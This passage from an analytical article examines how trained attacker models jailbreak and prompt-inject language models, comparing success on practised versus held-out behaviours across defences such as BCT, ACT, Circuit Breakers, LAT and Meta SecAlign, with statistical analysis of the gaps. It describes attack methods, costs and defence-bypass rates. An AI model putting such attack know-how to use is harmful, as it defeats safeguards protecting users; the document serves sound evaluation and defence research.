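| Second illegal drug | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

All of these are S scores, since every attacker had practised on the behaviour being scored. A developer who had run only direct reinforcement learning would have seen no attack earn even the lowest partial mark on three of the four behaviours after tens of thousands of adaptive attempts, and might well have concluded that the target was safe there. Yet the same target, with the same weights, gave full instructions to the other attackers in every training run.

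The researchers chose these four behaviours because they were hard to elicit. In a preliminary test, an attacker with no reinforcement learning had failed in all 5,120 attempts at each one, while the compliant copy of the target produced them readily. Almost every early attempt therefore earned no reward, and GRPO had little to learn from. The table shows how far apart S and V can be but is little guide to how often this happens. The researchers also tested four behaviours they hadn't selected for this target. On three of them, direct reinforcement learning succeeded on 86% to 91% of attempts, roughly level with the staged scheme. On the fourth it scored zero, and the staged scheme scored 71%.

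The staged scheme also requires the target's weights to build the compliant copy. An adversary who can only send messages to a commercial service couldn't train this way but could still send the resulting prompts, and V counts any prompt that works, however its author found it. The distinction hardly matters for an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, since anyone can download the weights. A training run on one behaviour cost about $50.

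The staged attackers' scores are also lower bounds, and they depend on training details unrelated to the target's safety. Against Google's Gemma 4, with a chemical-weapons request, the staged scheme worked reliably with six versions of the target. When the researchers used only three versions, with larger steps between them, all three training runs failed once they reached the original model. Someone who had tried only three versions would have reported a score near zero for a target that the scheme could break with six.

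### Twelve defences that looked strong

The same error has affected much of the published research on defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against most of them, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, the success rate rose from about 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters they tested, still let through 71% of attacks.

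These are seen-behaviour scores or something close to them. The researchers attacked four of the twelve defences with reinforcement learning, training the attacker on the same samples they scored it on, and they mention no separate set of behaviours for a final test. For the other eight defences, the automated attack was a search that also looked for a prompt for each test scenario, with up to 800 queries.

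This design suits their claim that the defences are breakable, i.e. that V is high. A low S wouldn't have proved that the defences are robust. They point out that, in general, an experiment can show that a defence is broken but can't show that it is robust.

Their own results include scores that were too low. Against MELON, which runs the model a second time on a dummy task to detect injected instructions, the search succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model. When the researchers told the search program how MELON works, it succeeded 95% of the time. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human red-teamers attempted, the search broke 69% and the humans together broke all 29. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people took part and the search had only one run at each scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%. Even so, a working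 attack existed for every scenario the search failed to break. Automated attacks have also improved since. *Claudini* reports that attack algorithms discovered by AI agents succeeded 100% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated methods in its comparison.

### Adaptive attacks can be weak too

The history of image classifiers suggests that evaluations can fail even when they use adaptive attacks, and that a trained attacker therefore doesn't solve the problem just by adapting. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. These researchers still circumvented thirteen defences with techniques that were already well known. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

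A trained attacker is an attempt to automate them, so this conclusion is directly relevant to S. Training does adapt the attacker to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker begin to target the specific mechanism of one defence partway through training. But training can only reinforce approaches that the attacker already tries occasionally, and it optimises for whatever the reward measures. Tramèr and colleagues found that several evaluations had optimised a quantity that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a working attack. An attacker trained on a badly chosen reward has the same problem, and more training won't fix it.

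Comparing an adaptive attack with a standard one can sometimes show that the adaptive attack is weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence against prompt injection that operates outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. V is at least as high as the success rate of any attack, so here it is at least 4.2%, and the adaptive attack fell short of it. The paper acknowledges that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

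This suggests tightening the bound by running several attacks and counting a behaviour as broken if any of them breaks it. The budget to report is then the sum of the attacks' budgets. The combined score is still a lower bound on V for that larger budget, but it is at least as high as the score of any one attack. Uesato and colleagues also propose asking, before trusting a low score, whether the evaluation would have found weaknesses if there were any. Burzyński and colleagues' compliant copy of the target offers a partial answer. If this copy, with its refusals weakened, readily produces the harmful content, a zero against the original can't be due to the model not knowing the answer. Either the refusals are holding or the attack is too weak, and the zero alone isn't enough to tell which.

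### One attacker for many behaviours

S can also fall short of what the fixed-goal adversary would achieve, because that adversary could train a specialist, an attacker that spends its whole training run on one behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' shared run, each behaviour accounted for only three of the 45 updates.

A shared attacker also uses the same weights for every behaviour. It could in principle read the request and learn a different approach for each one, but in practice it may settle on a mixture. Suppose that one approach succeeds on 5% of attempts at one behaviour and never on another, and that a second approach does the reverse. A specialist that always uses the right approach for its behaviour succeeds at least once in 40 attempts 87% of the time. A shared attacker that chooses between the two approaches at random succeeds on 2.5% of attempts, so its best-of-40 score is 64% on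 both behaviours, even though the target is equally vulnerable in both cases.

Training an attacker on a single behaviour doesn't always work better than training it on several. The method that failed in 40 of Burzyński and colleagues' 48 single-behaviour runs worked well when they trained one attacker on eight behaviours together, possibly because the easier behaviours gave it a start on the harder ones. But this doesn't make S an upper bound for the fixed-goal adversary, who can also train on other behaviours if that helps and then concentrate on the one they want. With the same total budget, their best option is at least as good as joint training, because joint training is one of their options.

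For a short list of especially dangerous behaviours, a developer can train both a shared attacker and a specialist for each behaviour, as an adversary would. At Burzyński and colleagues' price of about $50 a run, specialists for 15 behaviours would cost about $750. If a specialist breaks a behaviour that the shared attacker couldn't, the shared attacker's S was too low.

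## What do paired measurements show?

Two groups of researchers published paired scores in 2026, testing each trained attacker on behaviours it had practised and on behaviours it hadn't. The attacker scored higher on the practised behaviours in fewer than half of the pairs, although in principle it should usually do at least as well on them. The largest gap in favour of the practised behaviours was 61 points, and the largest in favour of the unpractised ones was 22.

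One set of scores comes from Shah and colleagues' tests of two defences. The other comes from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, in which Limbach and colleagues tested a new way of training attackers.

### Two kinds of consistency training

Shah and colleagues attacked five open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it. They tested each model without a defence and with two forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to treat an attacked prompt the way it treats a clean one. Each training pair consists of a clean prompt and a "wrapped" version of it that contains an attack.

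*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) is the defence from the first "Hacked!" example, which trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer as the clean one, chain of thought included. *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), works on the numbers inside the model instead. It minimises

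Σ ‖h_new(wrapped) − h_original(clean)‖²

where h is the model's internal activation at one layer and one token, and the sum runs over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. There are only about six of these tokens, mostly formatting markers between the user's message and the reply. ACT therefore acts just before the model starts to reason, while BCT trains on every word of the reasoning.

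For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request in plain words, and the wrapped prompt is a rewrite that gets the undefended model to comply. Each defence was trained on about 100 such pairs per model, plus harmless prompts to keep the model useful. The attackers later worked on a different set of 100 behaviours, all new to the defences, so "seen" and "held-out" refer only to whether the attacker had trained on a behaviour.

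Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker for every combination of target and defence, so the scores for ACT and BCT on the same model come from two different attackers, each adapted to the defence it faced.

### Jailbreak results

Each attacker trained on 15 behaviours, after early trials with all 100 gave worse results. It then had 40 attempts at each of the 100 behaviours, including the 85 held out from training. A behaviour counted as broken if any attempt scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, a judge model that rates how far a response complies with a harmful request. The percentages are shares of behaviours broken.

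| Target | BCT, seen | BCT, held-out | ACT, seen | ACT, held-out | No defence, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 67% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60% | 31% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 53% | 58% | 47% | 30% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 94% |

The most striking result is for Phi-4-reasoning defended with BCT, where the attacker broke 10 of the 15 behaviours it had practised and only 5 of the 85 it hadn't. Shah and colleagues also tried one static, ready-made jailbreak for each of 98 behaviours, and none worked on this model. The same defended model therefore looks perfectly safe when tested with static prompts, fairly safe on held-out behaviours and mostly broken on seen ones.

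The 61-point gap could come from wordings the attacker learned during training, from its store of successful prompts, or from an easier set of behaviours. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, but an adversary with a fixed goal would benefit from both the wordings and the store.

BCT on Qwen3-1.7B has a smaller gap, with 60% success on seen behaviours and 31% on held-out ones. The trained attacker had 40 attempts at each behaviour, yet the ready-made jailbreaks in the static test succeeded on 51% of behaviours with a single prompt each. A developer therefore shouldn't take the held-out score as an estimate of the target's overall vulnerability.

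With ACT on the same model, the order reverses. The attacker broke none of its 15 practised behaviours and about 12 of the other 85. The held-out result therefore exceeds the seen score of 0%, which Shah and colleagues' wording could lead a reader to take as an upper bound on this attacker's success elsewhere. With BCT on Qwen3-8B and on Gemma, the attacker also did worse on seen behaviours than on held-out ones. These gaps amount to only a few behaviours, though. The seen score of 20% with BCT on Qwen3-8B is three successes out of 15, and two more would have put it above the held-out score.

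The seen score is higher than the held-out score in three of the ten defended pairs, lower in five and equal in two. This count gives too much weight to GPT-OSS-20B, where each of the two gaps comes from a single held-out behaviour. The three gaps in favour of seen behaviours are 17, 29 and 61 points, and the largest gap in favour of held-out behaviours is 14 points.

Shah and colleagues' main jailbreak results combine all 100 behaviours. Since 85 of them are held-out, the combined score is usually close to the held-out one. For BCT on Phi-4-reasoning it is 15%, even though the attacker succeeded on two thirds of the behaviours it had practised on. The combined score would suit someone who practises on 15% of a list of goals and then draws one at random from the whole list, which matches neither of the two adversaries and is not how anyone attacks a model. Researchers who want a single figure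 would do better to choose either the seen or the held-out score and say which adversary it represents.

### Prompt-injection results

In the "Hacked!" experiment, the attackers had eight attempts at each of 100 practised tasks and 108 held-out ones. Only the target's task was new in the held-out set, since the attackers always tried to elicit the same word.

Shah and colleagues report these results both in a summary and in a fuller version with confidence intervals. The figures below are from the fuller version, with the summary's figure in brackets where it differs.

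| Target | No defence, seen | No defence, held-out | ACT, seen | ACT, held-out | BCT, seen | BCT, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 92.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 65.0% | 59.3% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 94.0% | 90.9% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 42.0% (42.4%) | 41.7% (42.6%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 32.0% | 37.0% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
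| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% (96.3%) | 100.0% | 100.0% (98.1%) |

The gaps are much smaller than for jailbreaks. The largest is 11.4 points, for BCT on Qwen3-1.7B, and ACT on the same model has a gap of 10 points in the same direction. GPT-OSS-20B has gaps of about 5 points in the opposite direction under both defences. A set of tasks can be easier against one model and harder against another, so there is no reason to expect the gap to have the same sign for every target.

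Some of the small gaps don't show whether practice helps, because the attackers already succeeded on nearly all the held-out tasks. Against the undefended models, they succeeded on 91% to 100% of both seen and held-out tasks, and their success rates against Gemma were nearly as high even with a defence. The jailbreak attackers' zeros against ACT on Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-8B are equally uninformative.

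Elsewhere, the injection attackers' unchanging goal probably kept the gaps small. Text that persuades the model to drop a translation and write "Hacked!" may well also work when the model is writing a shell command. The jailbreak attackers had to get different content for every behaviour, and a pretext that suits one request may be useless for another. The injection attackers also had more varied practice, with 100 tasks instead of 15.

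The two printed versions disagree in four of the 30 cells. The differences are all under four points, but so are the gaps they affect. For ACT on Gemma, the seen score is 2.7 points above the held-out score in the summary and 1 point below it in the fuller version. For BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, it is 0.2 points below in the summary and 0.3 above in the fuller version. A few of the figures, such as 50.2%, also can't be simple counts out of 100 tasks. They may be averages over several runs, or errors. Either way, the signs of these small gaps are not worth interpreting. The gaps on Qwen3-1.7B are identical in both versions.

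### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

Limbach and colleagues call their method Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). Their attacker starts as LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a text instead of writing it from left to right. It receives the description of a behaviour followed by 32 blank tokens, and the text it puts in the blanks is the attack. For each target, they train one attacker on all the training behaviours together.

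Training goes through up to six cycles:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts, or about 256 for each of 60 training behaviours, and the program sends them to the target.
2. StrongREJECT scores the responses.
3. For each behaviour, the program takes the highest-scoring 3% of prompts, about eight, and pairs them with the same number of lowest-scoring ones. A prompt must score at least 0.35 to qualify as a good example, so a behaviour that the target always refuses contributes no pairs in that cycle.
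4. DPO updates the attacker on these pairs, and the improved attacker writes the next batch.

Over six cycles this comes to 92,160 attempts, or 1,536 per training behaviour, not counting the extra samples that the program uses to determine when to stop. The evaluation adds 512 attempts for every behaviour. The target therefore receives about 2,048 attempts at a seen behaviour and 512 at a held-out one. This 4 to 1 ratio is the same as in Shah and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, but both totals are nearly 13 times as large.

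The 60 training behaviours and 40 held-out ones come from JailbreakBench, a public list of harmful requests, with every category equally represented in both sets. Limbach and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 0.8, a stricter threshold than Shah and colleagues' 0.5. They chose it because automated judges are too generous. When they had people check responses, the judges had overstated attack success rates by up to 213%.

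The clearest contrast is between two defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Circuit Breakers trains the model to divert its internal activations when it starts to process harmful content. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains it to behave safely while something disturbs those activations. IHO succeeded on 62% of seen behaviours and 72% of held-out ones against Circuit Breakers, and on 55% of seen behaviours and 45% of held-out ones against LAT. Although the lists of behaviours were the same, the held-out rate was 10 points higher than the seen rate for Circuit Breakers and 10 points lower for LAT.

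An earlier version of the paper, which used slightly different training settings, gives scores for eight targets at the same threshold. In this table, the detector is a separate model that inspects prompts and responses and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains the target model against small disturbances to its input.

| Target | Seen | Held-out | Seen minus held-out |
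|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 97% | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 60% | 72% | −12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 85% | −8 |
| Circuit Breakers | 63% | 80% | −17 |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | 43% | 65% | −22 |
| LAT | 58% | 53% | +5 |
| CAT | 65% | 60% | +5 |

The differences for Circuit Breakers and LAT have the same signs in both versions, although their sizes changed by 5 to 7 points. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of one training run. Both versions used the same lists of behaviours, so the agreement is no evidence that another choice of 60 and 40 would give the same signs.

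Limbach and colleagues attribute part of IHO's better performance on held-out behaviours to those behaviours being slightly easier on average, noting that the attacks they ran for comparison also scored higher on them. This is plausible for most of the table but can't explain the results for LAT or CAT, where IHO did worse on the held-out set. Against LAT, Guo and colleagues' attacker, which Limbach and colleagues used as published and did not train on either list, scored 28% on the seen list and 40% on the held-out list. If the held-out behaviours were also easier for IHO against LAT, training on the seen behaviours probably did help it, and the difference in difficulty hid part of the benefit.

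Training can also leave a much larger gap between seen and held-out behaviours. Padmakumar and colleagues' best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only 29% of the time on goals outside that domain. An untrained model scored 34% and 21% on the same two groups, so training added 51 points inside the domain and about 8 outside it. IHO's held-out behaviours came from the same list and categories as its training behaviours, which may be why it lost so little.

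### The same attacks under another scoring rule

The size of a gap also depends on what counts as a success. In the earlier version of the IHO results, lowering the success threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises IHO's scores to 100% for all eight targets on both seen and held-out behaviours, which removes the 17-point gap for Circuit Breakers.

Part of the reason is the large number of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless responses. With 512 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^512, or 99.4%, even if the attack never works. A pair of 100% scores may therefore reflect only the judge's mistakes, a problem that Limbach and colleagues raise themselves.

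They also propose Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS), a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold or budget. It applies the formula for estimating best-of-k success from stored attempts and averages the result over every budget up to the number stored, every threshold from 0 to 1, and all the behaviours. EVUS is therefore higher when attacks succeed quickly and get high scores. An EVUS of 1 would mean the judge gave every attempt full marks.

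IHO's EVUS against Circuit Breakers is 0.82 on both seen and held-out behaviours, and the two values are within 0.02 of each other for all eight targets. By EVUS, practice made almost no difference, although the success rates at the 0.8 threshold make it look as if practice made the attacker worse. These results are compatible because IHO's average performance over all thresholds and budgets was about equal on both sets, but responses severe enough to pass 0.8 were unevenly distributed between them. This strict threshold is the most relevant one for a developer worried about detailed harmful answers, but it also turns a small difference in severity into a large difference in the score.

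The choice of threshold makes the gaps in the two studies hard to compare. Shah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 with 40 attempts, and success rates on their defended models were well below 100%. At the same threshold, IHO's success rates reached 100% with 512 attempts.

### How the split changes a comparison between defences

Shah and colleagues designed their study to compare ACT with BCT. Irpan and colleagues had found the two roughly equal on models that don't reason at length, with BCT slightly ahead against jailbreaks. On reasoning models, ACT did better in most of the tests with trained attackers, but the size of its advantage depends on which behaviours are considered. The figures below are the attackers' success rate against BCT minus their success rate against ACT, in percentage points, so a positive number means ACT gave more protection.

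| Target | Jailbreak, seen | Jailbreak, held-out | Injection, seen | Injection, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 31 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 6 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 67 | 6 | −8 | −8 |

For Phi-4-reasoning, ACT's advantage against jailbreaks is 67 points on seen behaviours and 6 on held-out ones. A developer worried about an adversary with a fixed goal therefore has a strong reason to choose ACT for this model, but one worried only about an attacker reused on new requests might reasonably choose on other grounds, such as how well each version of the model does ordinary work. For Gemma, the advantage is larger on held-out behaviours (28 points) than on seen ones (one behaviour out of 15). Averaged over the five models, the advantage is 31 points on seen behaviours and 16 on held-out ones.

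The change in the advantage follows directly from the two gaps:

(advantage on seen) − (advantage on held-out) = (BCT's gap) − (ACT's gap)

where each gap is the seen score minus the held-out score. For Phi-4-reasoning this is 67 − 6 = 61 − 0. A split affects the comparison whenever the two defences have different gaps, and the effect is largest when the gaps have opposite signs. On Qwen3-1.7B, BCT's gap is +29 and ACT's is −14, so the advantage changes by 43 points.

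Using the same behaviours for both defences cancels out a difference in difficulty only if an easier set raises both scores by the same amount, which often isn't possible. ACT on Phi-4-reasoning scores 0% on both the seen and held-out sets. If its attacker has found nothing that works, a slightly easier set will still give 0%, but it could raise BCT's score considerably. An easy seen set would then exaggerate the difference between the defences.

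The injection columns are far more stable. No difference there changes by more than about 5 points between the two sets, so either set would lead to the same choice. BCT came out ahead only in these columns, and only on Phi-4-reasoning. However, it also cut that model's accuracy on a set of ordinary classification tasks from 70% to 7%, while ACT left it at 67%. BCT's attack success rate of 42% is not much of an achievement when the model gets nearly all of those ordinary tasks wrong.

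The split can also change how models rank, which matters to a developer choosing one to deploy. If all five models had BCT, Phi-4-reasoning would be the easiest to jailbreak on seen behaviours but the second hardest on held-out ones.

The split between seen and held-out behaviours reverses the order of the two defences in the IHO results, but never in Shah and colleagues' jailbreak results. In the IHO results, Circuit Breakers with a detector looks 15 points safer than LAT on seen behaviours (43% against 58%) but 12 points less safe on held-out ones (65% against 53%). A paper that reported only one set could have recommended either defence in good faith. Without the detector, LAT is ahead on both sets, but its lead grows from 7 points to 27 in the revised results.

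Such rankings also depend on the kind of attack. In *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways* (Gautam et al., 2026), BCT worked well against prefill attacks, which supply the beginning of the model's own reply, while methods that train internal activations either failed or suppressed harmless behaviour too. But when Avidan Shah and colleagues inserted a compliant chain of thought into the models' reasoning, every model trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT failed on most of them. The studies used different interventions on different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that one defence is stronger.

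Comparisons between attackers can be less sensitive to the split. Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers on 8 behaviours, chosen at random from 47, and tested them on the other 39, with three training runs for each method. Rewarding the attacker through a copy of the target with weakened refusals gave the highest average success per attempt on both sets of behaviours, against both targets. On held-out behaviours, this method reached 63%, compared with 56% for direct reinforcement learning and 54% for the staged scheme. A tester would have picked the same method whether they intended to reuse the attacker on new behaviours or attack only the practised ones.

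## When is a gap between the two scores real?

A gap between the seen and held-out scores is evidence that practice helped, but only if nothing else explains the gap. Chance can produce a gap, and so can an easier set of behaviours or a judge that makes more mistakes on one set. A real difference can disappear when both scores are close to 0% or both are close to 100%. Of the ten jailbreak gaps that Shah and colleagues measured on defended models, only the 61-point gap for BCT on Phi-4-reasoning is clearly too large to be due to chance.

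### Small samples

An attacker that breaks none of 15 behaviours may still be able to break others like them. If its true success rate were 10%, it would fail on all 15 about one time in five (0.9^15 = 21%). The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For *s* successes among *N* behaviours, the 95% interval is

(s + z²/2 ± z√(s(N − s)/N + z²/4)) / (N + z²), with z = 1.96

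When *s* is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(N + z²):

- 0 of 15: 3.84/18.84 = 20.4%
- 0 of 85: 3.84/88.84 = 4.3%

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), gives an interval of zero width in both cases, as if the attacker could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson intervals performed well at every size tested, from 3 to 100 questions.

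Where Shah and colleagues' attackers scored 0% on both sets, combining the two Wilson intervals puts the gap between −4 and +20 points, so practice could still have a substantial benefit.

The two largest gaps in favour of seen behaviours both come from BCT:

| Target | Seen | Held-out | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 of 15 (42–85%) | 5 of 85 (3–13%) | 61 points | 35 to 79 | 0.0000004 |
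| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 of 15 (36–80%) | 26 of 85 (22–41%) | 29 points | 3 to 51 | 0.04 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which works well with small counts. On Phi-4-reasoning, the attacker broke 15 of the 100 behaviours, and 10 of those were among the 15 seen behaviours. The test calculates how often a split at least this lopsided would occur if practice made no difference and the seen behaviours were a random draw, which is about four times in ten million.

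For Qwen3-1.7B, a random split would produce a gap as large as 29 points about one time in 25. That would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but this is one of ten. Ten independent tests at that threshold have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005, and Qwen3-1.7B's 0.04 is well above that. The 29-point gap is therefore suggestive, while the 61-point gap is convincing evidence that the two sets differed for that attacker. None of the other eight jailbreak gaps meets even the uncorrected threshold. In the largest reversal, ACT on Qwen3-1.7B, the attacker broke 12 held-out behaviours and no seen ones, but about one random split in eight would put all 12 successes in the held-out set.

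A much smaller gap can be equally strong evidence if the sample is larger. In the "Hacked!" experiment, the attacker succeeded on 92 of 100 seen tasks and 87 of 108 held-out ones against BCT on Qwen3-1.7B. This gap is only 11 points, but its p-value is 0.03, slightly lower than that of the 29-point jailbreak gap.

The smaller set limits how precisely the gap can be measured. With true rates near 50% on 15 seen behaviours and 30% on 85 held-out ones, the uncertainty in the gap is about ±27 points. Testing 8,500 held-out behaviours instead of 85 would reduce that uncertainty only to ±25.

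### Repeated attempts

Shah and colleagues made 40 attempts at each of the 15 seen behaviours, 600 in total. If all 600 failed, entering "0 of 600" into the Wilson formula would lower the upper limit from 20% to 0.6%. The 0.6% limit is wrong for any claim about behaviours in general, because the 40 attempts at one behaviour share whatever makes that behaviour easy or hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question for this reason.

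The *design effect* measures how much information the repetition wastes. With *m* attempts per behaviour and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same behaviour, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.2, the 600 attempts are equivalent to about 68 independent ones. At 0.5 they are equivalent to about 29, and at 1 to exactly 15.

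More attempts per behaviour reduce the uncertainty, but only up to a point. Suppose, as Miller does for exam questions, that the behaviours' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 15 behaviours, the standard error of the average per-attempt success rate is 12.9 points with one attempt per behaviour and 7.6 points with 40. More attempts cannot bring it below 7.5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of behaviours.

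A best-of-40 score avoids the pooling error because it counts each behaviour once, but behaviours can be related. An attacker that finds a good pretext for one fraud request will probably succeed on several others, so ten fraud requests provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), grouping questions by subject overturned verdicts between closely ranked models on a test with 12,032 questions. The intervals in the table above treat all behaviours as unrelated, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

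### One training run

A Wilson interval describes how the same attacker might do on other behaviours. It doesn't cover the possibility that a second training run, with the same settings but a different random seed, would produce a much better or worse attacker.

Success rates can vary greatly between training runs. Burzyński and colleagues trained three attackers on eight behaviours by direct reinforcement learning against Gemma 4. The attackers' average success rate on held-out behaviours was 7.0% per attempt, but two of them had almost no success on either set, so the third must have reached about 21%. A researcher who had trained only one attacker would have reported either a failed method or a moderately successful one. For one illegal-drug request to gpt-oss-120b, success rates across the three runs ranged from 2% to 27%.

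The gap should be calculated within each run and then averaged, because comparing the seen score of one run with the held-out score of another would mix the effect of practice with luck in training. A failed run scores near zero on both sets, so it has almost no gap. In an invented example, three runs have gaps of +20, +5 and −4 points. The average is +7, but with only three runs the 95% interval is about −23 to +37. Three runs are enough to show that training is unstable but not to measure a small gap.

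Shah and colleagues describe one attacker for each combination of target and defence, and Limbach and colleagues trained one per target. The tiny p-value for Phi-4-reasoning therefore applies only to that attacker. It rules out chance in the selection of behaviours as the cause of the gap, but an attacker from another training run might have a much smaller gap.

An evaluation against one target model also has a sample of one. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 mixtures of training data, with three pretraining seeds and two safety-training seeds for each. They measured how often each model complied with each of the same jailbreak prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models that differed only in the safety-training seed. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation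 to 0.811, nearly as low as the 0.779 between models trained on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A gap measured on one model can therefore be solid evidence about that model but is weak evidence about the defence in general. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model twice, but they can test the same defence on several models, as Shah and colleagues did.

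### Unequal difficulty

Statistical tests can't tell practice from an easier set of behaviours. Another attack, trained on neither set, can serve as a yardstick. If its success rate also differs between the sets, the difference can't come from practice. Subtracting it gives an adjusted gap:

adjusted gap = (trained attacker's seen − held-out) − (yardstick's seen − held-out)

Limbach and colleagues' results allow this calculation because they ran several other attacks on the same 60 seen and 40 held-out behaviours. Inpainting is the natural comparison, since IHO starts from that method and adds training to the same diffusion model. Against LAT, IHO's success rate was 10 points lower on the held-out behaviours than on the seen ones, while Inpainting's was 6 points higher. The held-out behaviours were apparently easier, so the adjusted gap (seen minus held-out) is 10 − (−6) = +16 points. Against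 Circuit Breakers, IHO's rate was 10 points higher on the held-out behaviours and Inpainting's was 7 points lower, so the adjusted gap is −10 − 7 = −17 points.

The adjustment makes the results harder to explain, because practice now appears to help by 16 points against one defence and hurt by 17 against the other, on the same behaviours. The results also change when the comparison is with PAIR, a search in which a language model keeps revising its prompt, or GCG, a search that uses the target's gradients to choose a suffix.

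| Yardstick | Its own gap, LAT | IHO's adjusted gap, LAT | Its own gap, Circuit Breakers | IHO's adjusted gap, Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +10 | – | −10 |
| Inpainting | −6 | +16 | +7 | −17 |
| Guo and colleagues' attacker | −16 | +26 | −4 | −6 |
| PAIR, larger budget | −7 | +17 | −7 | −3 |
| GCG | 0 | +10 | no successes | – |

The adjusted gap varies by 16 points across yardsticks on LAT and by 14 on Circuit Breakers, which is more than the original gaps. Its sign doesn't change with the yardstick, so practice probably helped against LAT. Against Circuit Breakers, the adjusted gap is within 6 points of zero on two of the three usable yardsticks.

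Sampling error alone could account for much of the disagreement. If successes by IHO and Inpainting were unrelated, each adjusted gap would have a standard error of about 13 points, and neither +16 nor −17 would be distinguishable from zero. The true error is probably smaller, because two attacks tend to succeed on the same behaviours. Comparing the attacks behaviour by behaviour accounts for this correlation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it increases precision without more data, but readers need published results for each behaviour to do it.

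A good yardstick should also have a success rate well away from 0% and 100%. GCG never succeeded against Circuit Breakers, so it could not show any difference in difficulty between the sets. PAIR, at 5% on the seen set and 12% on the held-out set, is not much better. It also helps if the yardstick works similarly to the trained attacker, since a behaviour that is easy for a gradient search may be hard for a persuasive pretext. The best choice is the attacker's own untrained version, with the same prompt length and number of attempts. Inpainting comes close, but Limbach and colleagues ran it with 64-token prompts and IHO with 32.

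### Thresholds and budgets

IHO's 10-point gaps against LAT and Circuit Breakers appear only at the judge threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, it broke every behaviour in both sets. In an example from Limbach and colleagues, a behaviour counts as safe at a threshold of 0.5 if all four responses score 0.49, but as broken if one scores 0.51 and the others score zero. A seen set full of near misses could therefore score 0%, while a held-out set with one marginal success per behaviour could score 100%.

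The yardsticks are just as sensitive to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, Inpainting does 7 points better on the seen behaviours against Circuit Breakers and 6 points worse against LAT. At 0.5, it does 2 points worse against Circuit Breakers and 2 points better against LAT. Which set was easier here depends on both the threshold and the defence, and any adjusted gap applies only to the threshold used to calculate it.

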